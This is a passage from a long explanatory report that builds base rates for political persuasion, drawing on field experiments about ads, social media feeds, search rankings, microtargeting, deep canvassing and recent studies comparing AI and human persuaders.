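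Removing the ads had no detectable effect on votes, turnout, donations, political knowledge or polarization. The data rule out an effect of more than 0.024 standard deviations on Donald Trump's favourability and of more than about 2.7 points on his lead in votes. In a third group, Meta removed only the ads that campaigns had targeted using their own data. Trump's vote rose slightly in that group, but Allcott and colleagues put this down to chance, partly because removing every political ad did not have the same effect.

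These results describe how campaigns used Facebook, mostly to reach people who already agreed with them. Of the presidential ads that users saw, 46 percent were for fundraising and only 26 percent were for persuasion. A campaign that aimed all its ads at undecided voters might have done better.

An advertising effect too small to detect can still be worth paying for. Allcott and colleagues estimate that $1,000 of Facebook ads could have gained a candidate as many as 30 net votes or none, counting a voter who switched sides as two. For comparison, they cite an estimate of about six votes per $1,000 for television ads.

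Other field tests of online ads have also found mostly small effects. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) found only a small effect on the Democratic vote share from ads that appeared more than 1.1 million times. Allcott and colleagues compared five earlier experiments, and in four of them the best estimate was less than one vote per 1,000 showings. The fifth, in Mexican municipal elections, used ads that told people how their local government had performed. Its estimate was 23 votes per 1,000 showings, but the standard error was 14.

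### Why turnout, primaries and ballot measures move more

A canvasser who urges a committed Democrat to vote is asking her to do something she already favours. The New Haven canvass is an early example that this can work well. To change her vote, the canvasser would have to give her a reason to abandon her party, and Kalla and Broockman argue that few such reasons are left by the autumn. By then, news coverage has told voters most of what they care to remember about the candidates. Fewer Americans than in the past hold views that conflict with their party's, so learning where a candidate stands usually confirms the choice a voter would have made anyway.

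This explanation implies that persuasion should work better without party labels, and it does in ballot measures and primaries. One study in Kalla and Broockman's collection measured the effect of mail on 12 ballot measures, which covered subjects from sentencing to teachers' pay. The effect was between 1.6 and 2.8 points for ten of them.

In a single visit, the North Carolina canvassers talked about the presidential and Senate races, then left flyers about the governor's race and a state supreme court race with no party labels on the ballot. The effect was about −1 point for president, 2 points for the Senate and 9 points for the court. The court estimate has a standard error of 4 points, and some people may have had the flyer in front of them when they answered the survey.

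Contests without party labels also tend to be less familiar, so the two causes are hard to separate. Hewitt and colleagues found larger effects in lower-level races even though those candidates had party labels, which suggests unfamiliarity matters too.

### Commercial advertising

Companies that advertise well-known brands are in much the same position as parties with well-known candidates, and most careful tests find small or undetectable effects on sales. In a 2021 study, the economists Bradley Shapiro, Günter Hitsch and Anna Tuchman examined television advertising for 288 consumer brands. Their estimates imply that a typical brand would sell only about 1 percent more if it doubled its advertising. When eBay stopped buying search ads in some regions, regular customers bought about as much as before, although the ads had attracted some new and occasional customers. Individual spending varies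 so much that even very large experiments can miss an effect big enough to pay for the ads, so commercial tests are better evidence against large effects than against small ones.

### Choosing the best message

Campaigns pay consultants to know what will persuade people, and Broockman, Kalla and colleagues tested whether they do in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (2024). They measured the effects of 172 written messages on 21 issues, such as legalizing marijuana and cancelling student debt, in an experiment with 23,167 people. They also asked 1,524 people who worked in politics, and 21,247 who did not, to predict which messages had worked best. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) reports that both groups did barely better than chance and that experience did not help. Stafford points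 out in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that the practitioners did not agree with one another either.

General theories do little better at predicting which ads will work. Hewitt and colleagues tested whether features such as an angry tone, an "everyday" speaker or high production values predicted an ad's effect. In 39 comparisons across election types, only pushiness had a consistent and statistically significant association. Pushier ads raised a candidate's favourability more, but they did not reliably win more votes.

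A persuader who can test messages doesn't need good intuitions. LLMs can write thousands of versions cheaply, and a company with millions of users can try them all. The gain from doing so depends on how much the messages differ and how precisely each test measures them. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the message that does best in testing should have a true effect of about

μ + k × τ² / √(τ² + σ²),

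where μ is the average effect, τ is the standard deviation of the true effects, and σ is the standard error of each test. The number k depends on how many messages compete. It is about 1.5 for 10 messages and 3.2 for 1,000.

For the 2020 presidential ads, the mean effect μ was about 0.85 points and the standard deviation of true effects τ was about 0.34. If tests measured effects perfectly, the best of 10 ads would have an effect of about 1.4 points and the best of 1,000 about 1.9. Real tests are noisy, and getting the standard error down to one point takes roughly 2,500 people per message. With that much noise, the ad that tested best among 1,000 would have a true effect of only about 1.2 points. The persuader would have tested ads on 2.5 million people to gain about a third of a point over an average ad.

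The 2018 races had a higher average effect, about 2.3 points, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The same testing would find a best message with an effect of about 6 points. So mass testing helps most in contests where messages already work fairly well, and does little to persuade an audience that has made up its mind. These figures are for opinions immediately after viewing, and they assume that AI messages would vary about as much as human ads. If LLMs produced more varied arguments, testing would help more.

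Even ordinary campaigns could benefit from testing. Simulations by Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a Senate campaign should often spend more than a tenth of its media budget on it.

### What this class predicts for chatbots

If a party's chatbot contacts voters about two well-known candidates in the last two months before an election, the forecast from this reference class is an effect close to zero, and probably below two points even among voters who have a real conversation with the chatbot. Earlier contact may move opinions by a few points, but little of that change is likely to last until election day.

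For a referendum on a carbon tax, the ballot measure experiments suggest that the chatbot would raise support by about 3 points among the people it reaches, with a plausible range of 1 to 5. If it reaches a fifth of voters, overall support would rise by about 0.6 points. The forecast should move towards zero if the parties campaign on opposite sides, and towards the top of the range if hardly anyone has heard of the proposal.

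Someone who expects more from AI will object that ads are brief, cannot answer questions, and are canceled out by rival ads. The evidence gives little support to the last objection. In a randomized experiment, the other side's ads reach the treatment and control groups alike, so they cannot hide an effect by offsetting it in only one group. On Facebook, partisans mostly saw their own party's ads, and removing those ads still made no detectable difference. Competition may still limit persuasion because voters who have heard both sides for months have little left to learn, but that would also apply to a chatbot talking to the same voters.

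The objection that campaign messages are one-way is only partly right, because canvassers talk with voters. Their average effect near a general election was about half a percentage point. But canvassers also follow scripts, and few could explain how a carbon tax would change a particular household's heating bill. Longer, less scripted visits, known as deep canvassing, have shifted some attitudes more.

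The strongest part of the objection is that these contacts are brief. Most of the experiments measure the effect of one more ad or visit. Coppock and colleagues note that small effects could add up over a long campaign if each extra ad worked nearly as well as the one before. This is possible, since their ads worked about as well in battleground states, where people see far more political ads, as they did elsewhere. Even the Facebook users who kept their political ads saw only about 130 of them in six weeks, and could scroll past most of them in seconds. No voters in these studies received hours of persuasion from one source, as they could from an assistant they consult every day.

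## Recommendation feeds, search rankings and targeted messages

People see a political ad for seconds, but many spend hours each week on social media. Before the 2020 American election, researchers tracked the phones of a group of Facebook users, who spent about 43 minutes a day in the app, or some 30 hours over six weeks. A feed influences people mainly through the selection of posts they see, rather than through a message of its own. The platform's software predicts how likely a user is to click on, like, share or comment on each available post. It puts the posts with the highest scores near the top, so a user who stops scrolling after 100 posts doesn't see those ranked lower.

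Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) measured this selection in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They recorded the first 100 posts that users of X, formerly Twitter, would see under each of two settings. The chronological setting shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first, while the algorithmic setting reorders posts and adds some from other accounts. The algorithmic feed contained 58 percent fewer posts from news organizations and 27 percent more from political activists than the chronological feed, and its average post had almost five times as many likes.

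An assistant that answers a question about a carbon tax selects what to include, as a feed does. It may mention heating bills and leave out the rebate without saying anything false. Feeds are therefore a useful reference class for influence through selection, although experiments on them usually measure affective polarization rather than support for a policy. Affective polarization is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. Researchers report it in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread.

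### Meta's experiments in the 2020 election

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics to change what consenting users saw around the 2020 election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) removed reshared posts. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) showed people less from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) paid people to leave the platforms.

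| Change | Participants | Duration | Effect on exposure | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | About 23,000 on Facebook, 21,000 on Instagram | 3 months | On Facebook, uncivil posts fell by almost half; posts from untrustworthy sources rose by over two-thirds | None detected on polarization or political knowledge |
| No reshares | About 23,000 on Facebook | 3 months | Much less political news | None detected on polarization; participants knew less about the news |
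| Less like-minded content | 23,377 on Facebook | 3 months | Like-minded share of posts fell from 53.7% to 36.2% | None detected on eight measures |
| Deactivation | 19,857 on Facebook, 15,585 on Instagram | 6 weeks, against 1 week for the control group | Daily use fell by about 83% | None detected on polarization or turnout |

These are large, careful experiments, but some of the changes they made were smaller than they look. In the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, the average participant in the control group saw 267 posts a day. For the median American user, only about 7 percent of posts concerned politics, and about 55 percent of those came from like-minded sources. If participants resembled that user, they saw about ten like-minded political posts a day, and cutting these by a third removed only about three. Participants also became more likely to click on or react to the like-minded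 posts they still saw.

Deactivation was a much stronger treatment. Allcott and colleagues found that people who left Facebook scored 0.10 standard deviations lower on knowledge of recent news, though they may have become slightly better at spotting false stories. Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote was about 1.2 percentage points lower among them, a difference that fell just short of the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Any effect on issue polarization was smaller than 0.04 standard deviations.

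An earlier deactivation experiment, before the 2018 midterms, reduced polarization on issues by 0.10 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues suggest that leaving Facebook has less effect during a presidential campaign because people get so much political information elsewhere. The two experiments also asked about different issues, which could explain some of the difference in results. The effect also depends on what people do instead of using Facebook. When researchers paid users in Bosnia and Herzegovina to leave Facebook during a week of genocide commemorations in 2019, those users came to regard other ethnic groups less favourably, particularly if they lived among people of their own group. Facebook may have been more ethnically mixed than their offline surroundings.

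Meta could not block publication of the 2020 results, but it influenced which questions the researchers studied. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) quotes the project's independent rapporteur, Michael Wagner, who called the work rigorous but said that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence" of the researchers. In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues reported that Meta had made emergency changes to its ordinary algorithm around the election, which reduced misinformation. The control groups may therefore have seen less misinformation than usual.

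### Experiments on X and YouTube

In the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 of its American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to keep that setting for about seven weeks. About a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed, and some of them were assigned the algorithmic feed for the first time. Compared with similar users who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Party identity and affective polarization did not change.

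The shifts on Trump and Ukraine imply persuasion rates of roughly 7 percent (0.055 / 0.804) and 11 percent (0.074 / 0.666). These rates are similar to those for Fox News, but the calculation counts the whole algorithmic feed as a single message and uses two of the outcomes that moved. The algorithm only slightly increased the share of conservative posts that users saw, from 14.6 to 17.1 percent.

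Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it. Gauthier and colleagues attributed this partly to the accounts people follow. Users who found conservative activists through the algorithm began to follow them, so the activists' posts also appeared in their chronological feeds. This could help explain Meta's null results, since its experiments also took the algorithm away from people who had used it for years. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may respond differently to political content than people who were used to the algorithm, and Gauthier and colleagues' experiment cannot rule that out.

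Other experiments changed the content of feeds more directly. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used an LLM to find posts on X that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. A browser extension then moved these posts down some people's feeds and added more of them to others'. The experiment had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days, and the extension changed their feeds for the last seven. People who saw 91 percent fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more of them felt 2.5 degrees colder. The final survey came a day after the experiment, so the study could not measure how long the change lasted.

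*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test of the same idea on Facebook, X and Reddit. The researchers assigned 9,386 people either to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, which promoted content such as constructive posts, reliable news or posts likely to appeal to both parties. Over up to six months around the 2024 election, the new rankings taken together reduced affective polarization by 0.03 standard deviations, or about 1.5 degrees in the gap between people's feeling-thermometer ratings of the two parties. They had no detectable effect on news knowledge or support for political violence. The browser extension that reordered the feeds worked only on desktop computers, so participants who also used their phones saw the new rankings only part of the time.

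In four experiments with about 9,000 people, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that video recommendations had little effect on opinions, apart from a slight move to the right among conservatives. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, they built a copy of YouTube, whose recommendations have a reputation for leading viewers to ever more extreme videos. In three of the experiments, participants watched a first video on gun control or the minimum wage and then chose among recommendations that either mostly agreed with it or were evenly balanced. Most kept choosing videos that suited their existing views whichever recommendations they got. In the fourth, participants watched a fixed sequence that became more extreme. People watched for 23 minutes on average, according to *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, a summary from the University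 of Pennsylvania's CSSLab.

The amount of politics in a feed probably explains much of the difference between platforms. About half of the posts in the algorithmic feeds that Gauthier and colleagues recorded were political, compared with about 7 percent for the median Facebook user. Slant also matters, because an algorithm that promotes both sides equally may move individual users without changing the average opinion. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts more strongly than liberal ones, so its effects were less likely to cancel out.

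The choice of outcome matters at least as much. On X, the algorithm changed people's views of current events but not their party, so a forecaster who looked only at partisanship would have concluded that it had no effect.

### What short trials can miss

Suppose Facebook had caused all of the growth in affective polarization in the United States. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that polarization has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, so three months without Facebook would prevent about 0.005 standard deviations of growth. The smallest effect on polarization that Nyhan and colleagues could reliably detect was 0.019. Their experiment would have missed the effect even under this extreme assumption, unless leaving Facebook also reversed some of the earlier growth.

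Experiments on individuals also leave everyone else's feed unchanged. A participant with a calmer feed still talks to friends who have the ordinary one, and politicians and journalists still write for the ordinary algorithm. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that posts chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking made readers feel worse about the other party than posts in chronological order did. If such posts reach more people, their writers have a reason to write more of them. Everyone then sees angrier posts, including the control group, so comparing the two groups will miss the change.

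None of this is evidence that the hidden effects are large. American polarization was growing for decades before Facebook existed, so social media cannot be the whole cause. But the null results do not justify forecasting no effect from a technology that changes what most of a country reads.

Experiments on AI assistants can go wrong in the same way. Taking a slanted assistant away from people who have used it for two years may show no effect because they have already formed opinions and habits. Studying people who are just starting to use one would be better. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) did something similar with video, encouraging young American adults to follow progressive creators during the 2024 campaign and paying some of them to pass quizzes on the creators' non-political content. People in the quiz group moved left on policy.

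### Search engines and the order of answers

A search engine is the closest older case to an AI assistant, because people come to it with a question and usually assume that it is neutral. In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments, with 4,556 undecided voters in total, on what they called the search engine manipulation effect. Participants read short descriptions of two candidates and said whom they would vote for. They then spent up to 15 minutes using a mock search engine that offered 30 real web pages. The pages were ranked to favour one candidate for some participants, the rival for others, and neither for the rest. After searching, participants said again whom they would vote for.

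Epstein and Robertson concluded that biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20 percent or more. This figure is the relative increase in the number of people who chose the favoured candidate, though many readers take it to mean 20 percentage points. If 50 of 100 people preferred that candidate at first and 60 did afterwards, the increase is 20 percent. When half of participants start on each side, this measure equals the persuasion rate.

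The increase was about 37 to 63 percent in the four experiments with Americans, who chose between candidates in an Australian election that few of them knew anything about. It was about 11 percent in the fifth, which took place in India during the 2014 national election and used the real candidates. Familiarity with the candidates seems to have removed most of the effect, although the Indian participants were still undecided and answered immediately after searching.

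The Indian figure is therefore the better base rate for most elections, though it is probably still too high. In the experiments, researchers supplied every page, gave voters no time to hear anything else and measured only stated preferences. They also tested rankings far more one-sided than real search engines are known to use. Robertson later led a study of actual Google searches and found that the news people chose to visit was more partisan than the results Google showed them. In a follow-up to the ranking experiments, warning people about the bias reduced the effect, and alternating results that favoured each candidate largely removed it.

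The effect could be larger for assistants than for search engines. A searcher who distrusts the first result can see nine others below it, while an assistant usually gives one answer and selects the sources for it. A user can still ask for the other side's arguments, but has to think to do so. A persuasion rate above 11 percent is plausible immediately after a slanted answer about an obscure ballot measure. The evidence on campaign contact is a better guide for a well-known candidate near an election.

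### Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge, a number Facebook later put at up to 87 million. The data came through a personality quiz app, which about 270,000 people had installed and which also collected data about their friends. Cambridge Analytica had worked for Trump's 2016 campaign and boasted that it could predict the personality of every adult in the United States and choose messages to match. Many commentators concluded that it had helped decide the election.

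Cambridge Analytica did breach people's privacy, but there was never good evidence that its targeting changed many votes. Trump campaign staff said they had not used its personality profiles. Britain's data protection regulator examined the company's files and reported in 2020 that it had mostly used common commercial methods and that some of the company's own staff had doubted its claims. Public forecasts of its influence relied on sales material and on research showing that Facebook "likes" could predict personality, but predicting a trait does not mean knowing which message will persuade people who have it.

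### What matching a message to a person adds

A persuader gains from personalization only if people respond differently to the same messages and the persuader can predict those differences. Suppose a campaign has several messages that work equally well on average and picks the most promising one for each person. The expected gain is roughly

gain = k × ρ × τ,

where τ is the standard deviation of a person's response to different messages after removing each message's average effect, and ρ is the correlation between the predicted and the true responses. As in the formula for picking the best of many tested messages, k is about 1.5 for ten messages. If τ is 1 percentage point and ρ is 0.3, the gain is 0.45 points. A campaign with perfect predictions would gain 1.5 points. These figures are invented, but they show why a large file of personal data may be worth little if it barely predicts how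 people respond.

The best-known evidence for a large gain from targeting comes from Sandra Matz and colleagues, who in 2017 reported three advertising experiments that reached more than 3.5 million Facebook users. They guessed users' personalities from the pages those users liked, and wrote different ads for extraverts and introverts, or for people who were more and less open to new experiences. Ads that matched the audience's personality got up to 40 percent more clicks and up to 50 percent more purchases than mismatched ads.

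Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson replied that the comparison was not properly randomized. Facebook's system shows each ad to the members of an audience it predicts are most likely to respond, so the matching and mismatching ads could have reached different kinds of people. Matz and colleagues defended their conclusion, but the objection is serious. Purchases were also rare. In the largest experiment, about 3.1 million people saw a beauty retailer's ads, and 390 bought something. Even a 50 percent increase from such a low level is weak evidence that ads can change someone's vote.

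Ben Tappin and colleagues asked in 2023 how much a campaign gains by targeting its messages instead of showing everyone its best one. They tested many ads on two policies, an immigration bill and a universal basic income, and used machine learning to work out which ad worked best on which people. In a new experiment, the targeted ads had an effect at least 70 percent larger on average than the alternatives, which included the best single ad. But most of the advantage came from one of the two policies. Targeting people by more than one personal characteristic did not help, and the gain was smaller when the campaign used targeting to choose which issue to talk about.

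The strongest evidence for microtargeting supports a fairly ordinary method. A campaign that tested its ads and knew which party each voter supported might get most of the benefit without personality profiles.

### Personalized messages written by LLMs

Until recently, a campaign could target only the messages its staff had already written. An LLM can write a new one for every voter, which might greatly increase the gain from targeting. Experiments so far have produced conflicting results on whether it does.

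Matz and colleagues studied the question again in 2024, using messages written by ChatGPT. Participants found product ads and appeals for climate action more persuasive when ChatGPT had tailored them to the participant's personality, politics or moral values. The same year, Almog Simchon, Matthew Edwards and Stephan Lewandowsky reported a similar result for political ads. They warned of a "manipulation machine" that could infer personality from what people read and adapt ads automatically. Stafford replotted data from that work and found that whether an ad matched the person made much less difference than which ad it was, and that people differed even more in how persuasive they found ads in general.

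Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found no advantage from personalizing messages. In their 2024 experiment with 8,587 people, GPT-4 wrote personalized messages using participants' demographic and political details. These moved opinions by 4.8 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for generic messages from the same model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results imply a 95 percent interval of about −3.6 to 0.9 points for the gain from personalization, so it is unlikely to have increased the effect by more than about 15 percent.

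In 2025, Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported what looks like a large benefit from targeting. They had 900 people debate another person or GPT-4 briefly online, and in some debates they gave the opponent the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, job status and party. GPT-4 with this information had 81 percent higher odds of increasing a participant's agreement with its side than a human without it. If the human had a 50 percent chance of success, GPT-4 would have a chance of about 64 percent. Without the information, GPT-4's odds were only about a fifth higher than the human's, and that difference could have been due to chance.

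The disagreement is smaller than the headlines suggest, because the experiments measured different things:

- **The comparison.** The 81 percent compares a personalized machine with an uninformed human, so it combines the effect of personalization with that of using GPT-4. Other studies compare matching messages with mismatching ones. If a generic ad moves opinion by 5 points, a matching one by 5.5 and a mismatching one by 4.5, the gap is 1 point, but a campaign that starts with the generic ad gains only half a point.
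- **The outcome.** Matz and Simchon relied heavily on people's ratings of how persuasive a message seemed, while Hackenburg and Margetts used the more reliable measure, opinions on the issue itself.
- **The information.** Personality, moral values and basic demographics may differ in how well they predict a person's response, and nobody has compared them all in the same experiment.
- **The format.** In a debate, the model can use what it knows about someone several times and see how they react. In a single message it has one chance to guess.

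*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the largest test in conversation, found that personalization added less than one percentage point on average. This gives little support for a big effect, although the conversational format could be the most important difference between chatbots and earlier technologies.

To estimate the effect of a single targeted message, a forecaster could reasonably multiply the effect of a good generic message by 1.1, with a range from 1 to 1.3. A factor as high as 1.7 needs specific evidence, such as tests showing that different groups respond to quite different arguments about the same policy. The multiplier should be closer to 1 when the base rate comes from chatbot conversations, because a chatbot that answers each person's objections already adapts to that person, and a second adjustment would count part of the benefit twice.

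These factors do not cover an assistant that stores months of conversations. Those conversations might reveal which worries matter most to a user and which sources the user believes, and no model in these experiments had that information. The forecaster should allow for a larger gain from such an assistant, perhaps up to a factor of 2, but keep the central estimate low until someone measures the effect.

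In the carbon tax referendum, personalizing the messages would raise the estimate based on the ballot measure experiments from about 3 points to only 3.3. The forecaster would learn more from whether voters have already made up their minds about the tax than from how much the campaign knows about each of them.

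## Persuasion in conversation, by people and by AI

Human conversation is the reference class that best matches a chatbot's interactivity, because a person, unlike an advertisement, a feed or a broadcast, can answer an objection. This ability doesn't guarantee success, since ordinary canvassers have an average effect close to zero on vote choice near a general election. But some kinds of conversation have done better, and recent comparisons between people and AI help to explain why.

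### Deep canvassing

In December 2014, Miami-Dade County, Florida, passed a law protecting transgender people from discrimination. Two LGBT organizations feared a backlash and sent staff and volunteers door to door. They used a method called deep canvassing, in which canvassers ask about voters' views and experiences without condemning the answers. The canvassers asked people to recall a time when others had judged them for being different and encouraged them to see a parallel with the lives of transgender people. The conversations lasted about ten minutes.

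David Broockman and Joshua Kalla measured the results in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016). The method needed a careful test, because *Science* had retracted an earlier paper about canvassing by one of the same organizations. Broockman and Kalla first recruited 1,825 registered voters for a general online survey, then randomly assigned them to a conversation about transgender people or one about recycling. The canvassers found 501 of them at home. Follow-up surveys ran for three months. They looked like a continuation of the first survey and included dozens of unrelated questions.

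People in the first group rated transgender people about 10 points more warmly on a 100-point scale, and the difference persisted. For comparison, Americans' average rating of gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The effect on support for the law was less clear. It did not appear until the third follow-up survey, when Broockman and Kalla added a definition of "transgender" to the question, and it was then 0.36 points on a scale from −3 to 3.

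*Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reported three larger experiments with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, averaged over all follow-up surveys.

| Experiment | Content | Everyone who came to the door or phone | People who began the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, 2016 paper | Stories and arguments about transgender people | 0.16 | 0.22 |
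| Experiment 1 | Stories and arguments about unauthorized immigrants | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Experiment 1 | The same arguments without the stories | 0.02, not significant | 0.03 |
| Experiment 2 | Personal and video stories about transgender people | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Experiment 2 | Video stories only | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Experiment 3 | Personal stories by phone | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The later effects are at most half the size of the first, so a forecaster should start from about 0.08. If opinion is evenly split, a shift of that size adds about 3 percentage points to the side the canvassers favour. This is consistent with the immigration experiment, where the average share of pro-immigrant policies that people supported rose by 2.2 points and the share they strongly supported rose from 29 to 33 percent.

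These effects lasted unusually long. In the immigration experiment, the effect on policy views was 0.11 standard deviations after a week, 0.06 after a month and 0.08 after three to six months. But the first survey came four days after the visit, so the surveys would have missed any steep fall before then.

The most surprising result is that the arguments-only visits had no detectable effect, because they resemble an ordinary canvass. They were also shorter, lasting about 5 minutes compared with 11. Kalla and Broockman doubt that length explains the difference, since longer conversations were no more effective in their second experiment. All of these studies concerned attitudes towards a group of people, and stories may be less effective at changing views on a policy such as a carbon tax.

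### Does listening persuade?

Deep canvassers listen as well as talk, and many people assume that the listening makes voters less defensive. Erik Santoro and colleagues tested this in *Listen for a change?* (2025). Professional canvassers held ten-minute video conversations about unauthorized immigration with 1,485 Americans. The researchers independently randomized whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an immigrant and whether the canvasser listened attentively and without judgment.

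The story reduced prejudice and changed policy views, and the effects were still present five weeks later. Good listening improved people's opinion of the canvasser and made them think harder about the subject, but it didn't make the conversation more persuasive. Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, also traced the success of deep canvassing to one ingredient, "perspective-getting", which means hearing about the experiences of someone in the other group. That doesn't require much conversation, and in the table above a video did about as well as an exchange of personal stories.

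The listening experiment suggests that patience makes a persuader more likeable but no more convincing in any one conversation. Some forecasters expect AI to persuade because it never gets impatient or offended, and that could still happen over a longer period if people return to a chatbot because they like it.

### Friends and households

The effect of messages between friends is hard to study because people choose which friends to contact. Researchers can assign volunteers contacts at random, but some may be people the volunteers wouldn't message as friends, such as a boss or former boyfriend. In *Assessing the Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Turnout*, Schein, Vafa and colleagues avoided this problem by using the phone app Outvote. Before the 2018 American midterm elections, users picked the friends they wanted to remind to vote, and the app quietly skipped one in twenty of them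 at random.

In 2018, texts that app users sent to their friends raised turnout by an estimated 8.3 percentage points, a very large effect for a text message. The 95 percent interval is wide (1.2 to 15.3) because many users never sent the messages they had planned and some messaged friends the app had skipped. A repeat in the 2020 election gave a smaller estimate of 2.2 points (−2.3 to 6.7). About 98 percent of the 2018 messages used the app's standard wording or something close to it, so any advantage came from who sent the message rather than its content.

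People also influence those they live with. Before a 2012 election for police commissioner in Birmingham, England, researchers phoned some two-voter households to encourage them to vote. According to *Causal Spillover Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (2020), which reanalysed the data, the call raised turnout by about 7 percentage points among people who took it while the other voter in the household got no call, and raised the other voter's turnout by about 10 points. In a trial by the American campaign group Vote Rev, texts to people who had voted early raised their roommates' turnout from 29.7 to 30.8 percent, an increase just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

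An experiment on 61 million Facebook users in 2010 suggested the same conclusion. A message about voting seemed to affect the close friends of those who saw it but not their distant friends, although *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) notes a flaw in how the researchers separated direct from indirect effects.

All these studies measured turnout. Most people already believe they should vote, so a friend only has to remind them. Changing a friend's mind about a tax is a different task, so 8 points isn't a suitable base rate for it.

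### Close relationships and opinions

The best causal evidence on opinions comes from universities that assign first-year roommates more or less at random. Logan Strother and colleagues surveyed more than 1,600 students at two large American universities twice, seven months apart. Times Higher Education reports that the share calling themselves liberal or far left fell from 47 to 44 percent, while the share calling themselves conservative or far right rose from 18 to 19 percent. The researchers write on TheScienceBreaker that most students' ideology stayed the same, but those who changed tended to move towards their roommate's. Their paper's title calls the influence "modest but significant".

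Matthew Pietryka and Brad Gomez matched more than 2,000 students to official voting records. They found that a randomly assigned roommate can affect turnout as much as a parent does, though the effect differs between men and women (PoliSciData, *College Roommates Shape Voting as Much as Parents*).

Roommates live together for months, so they resemble an AI companion much more than a canvasser does. They may never become friends, though, and closeness seems to matter. *Understanding the role of depressive symptoms in academic outcomes* cites research in which binge drinking spread more readily between roommates who were best friends. Time may also matter. *Heterogeneous peer effects of college roommates on academic performance*, a study of 5,272 undergraduates, found that roommates' grades became more alike the longer they lived together. Neither study measured beliefs, so these results are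 only weak evidence that a close or long relationship would change opinions more than living with a typical first-year roommate does.

There is almost no comparable evidence on spouses, clergy or high-control groups such as cults, because researchers cannot randomly assign people to marry or to join a sect. Barnes's comparison between an AI companion and a charismatic spouse therefore still has no measured base rate. The closest causal evidence on clergy is the study of Father Coughlin's broadcasts, but his listeners heard him on the radio and did not know him as their parish priest.

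Researchers have at least some descriptive figures for high-control groups. The sociologist Eileen Barker followed about 1,000 people who attended residential workshops run by the Unification Church, often called the Moonies, near London in 1979. About nine in ten did not join, and fewer than one in twenty were still members two years later. Everyone in her study had agreed to attend, so the rate for the general public would be lower. But the group changed nearly everything about the lives of the few who stayed. An average effect therefore describes the group's influence poorly, and the same could be true of AI companions.

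### AI against five groups of people

Until recently nobody knew how AI compared with people who are good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments that Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, British participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, typed back and forth with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

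The human persuaders came from five groups. The first was a representative sample of online workers. The second was the top tenth of 1,154 workers who had competed in a persuasion tournament. The third was professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. The fourth was competitive debaters, including four world champions, who helped choose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The fifth was 43 of those debaters, who returned after eight hours of coaching in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. The top persuader in each group except the first could win £1,000.

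| Persuaders | Number | Effect against control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached debaters | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Effects are in points on the 100-point scale. Practice and talent helped, but less than one might expect. The world-class debaters were only about a point better than the tournament winners, and the extra point from coaching could have been due to chance. The best person had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI in the same experiments. Among participants who had opposed the policy at the start, 48 percent of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the human groups.

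In the fourth experiment, which measured behaviour, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Their persuader was either the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 percent of the bonus and the AI by 21.3 percent. The AI persuaded more people to donate and persuaded donors to give more.

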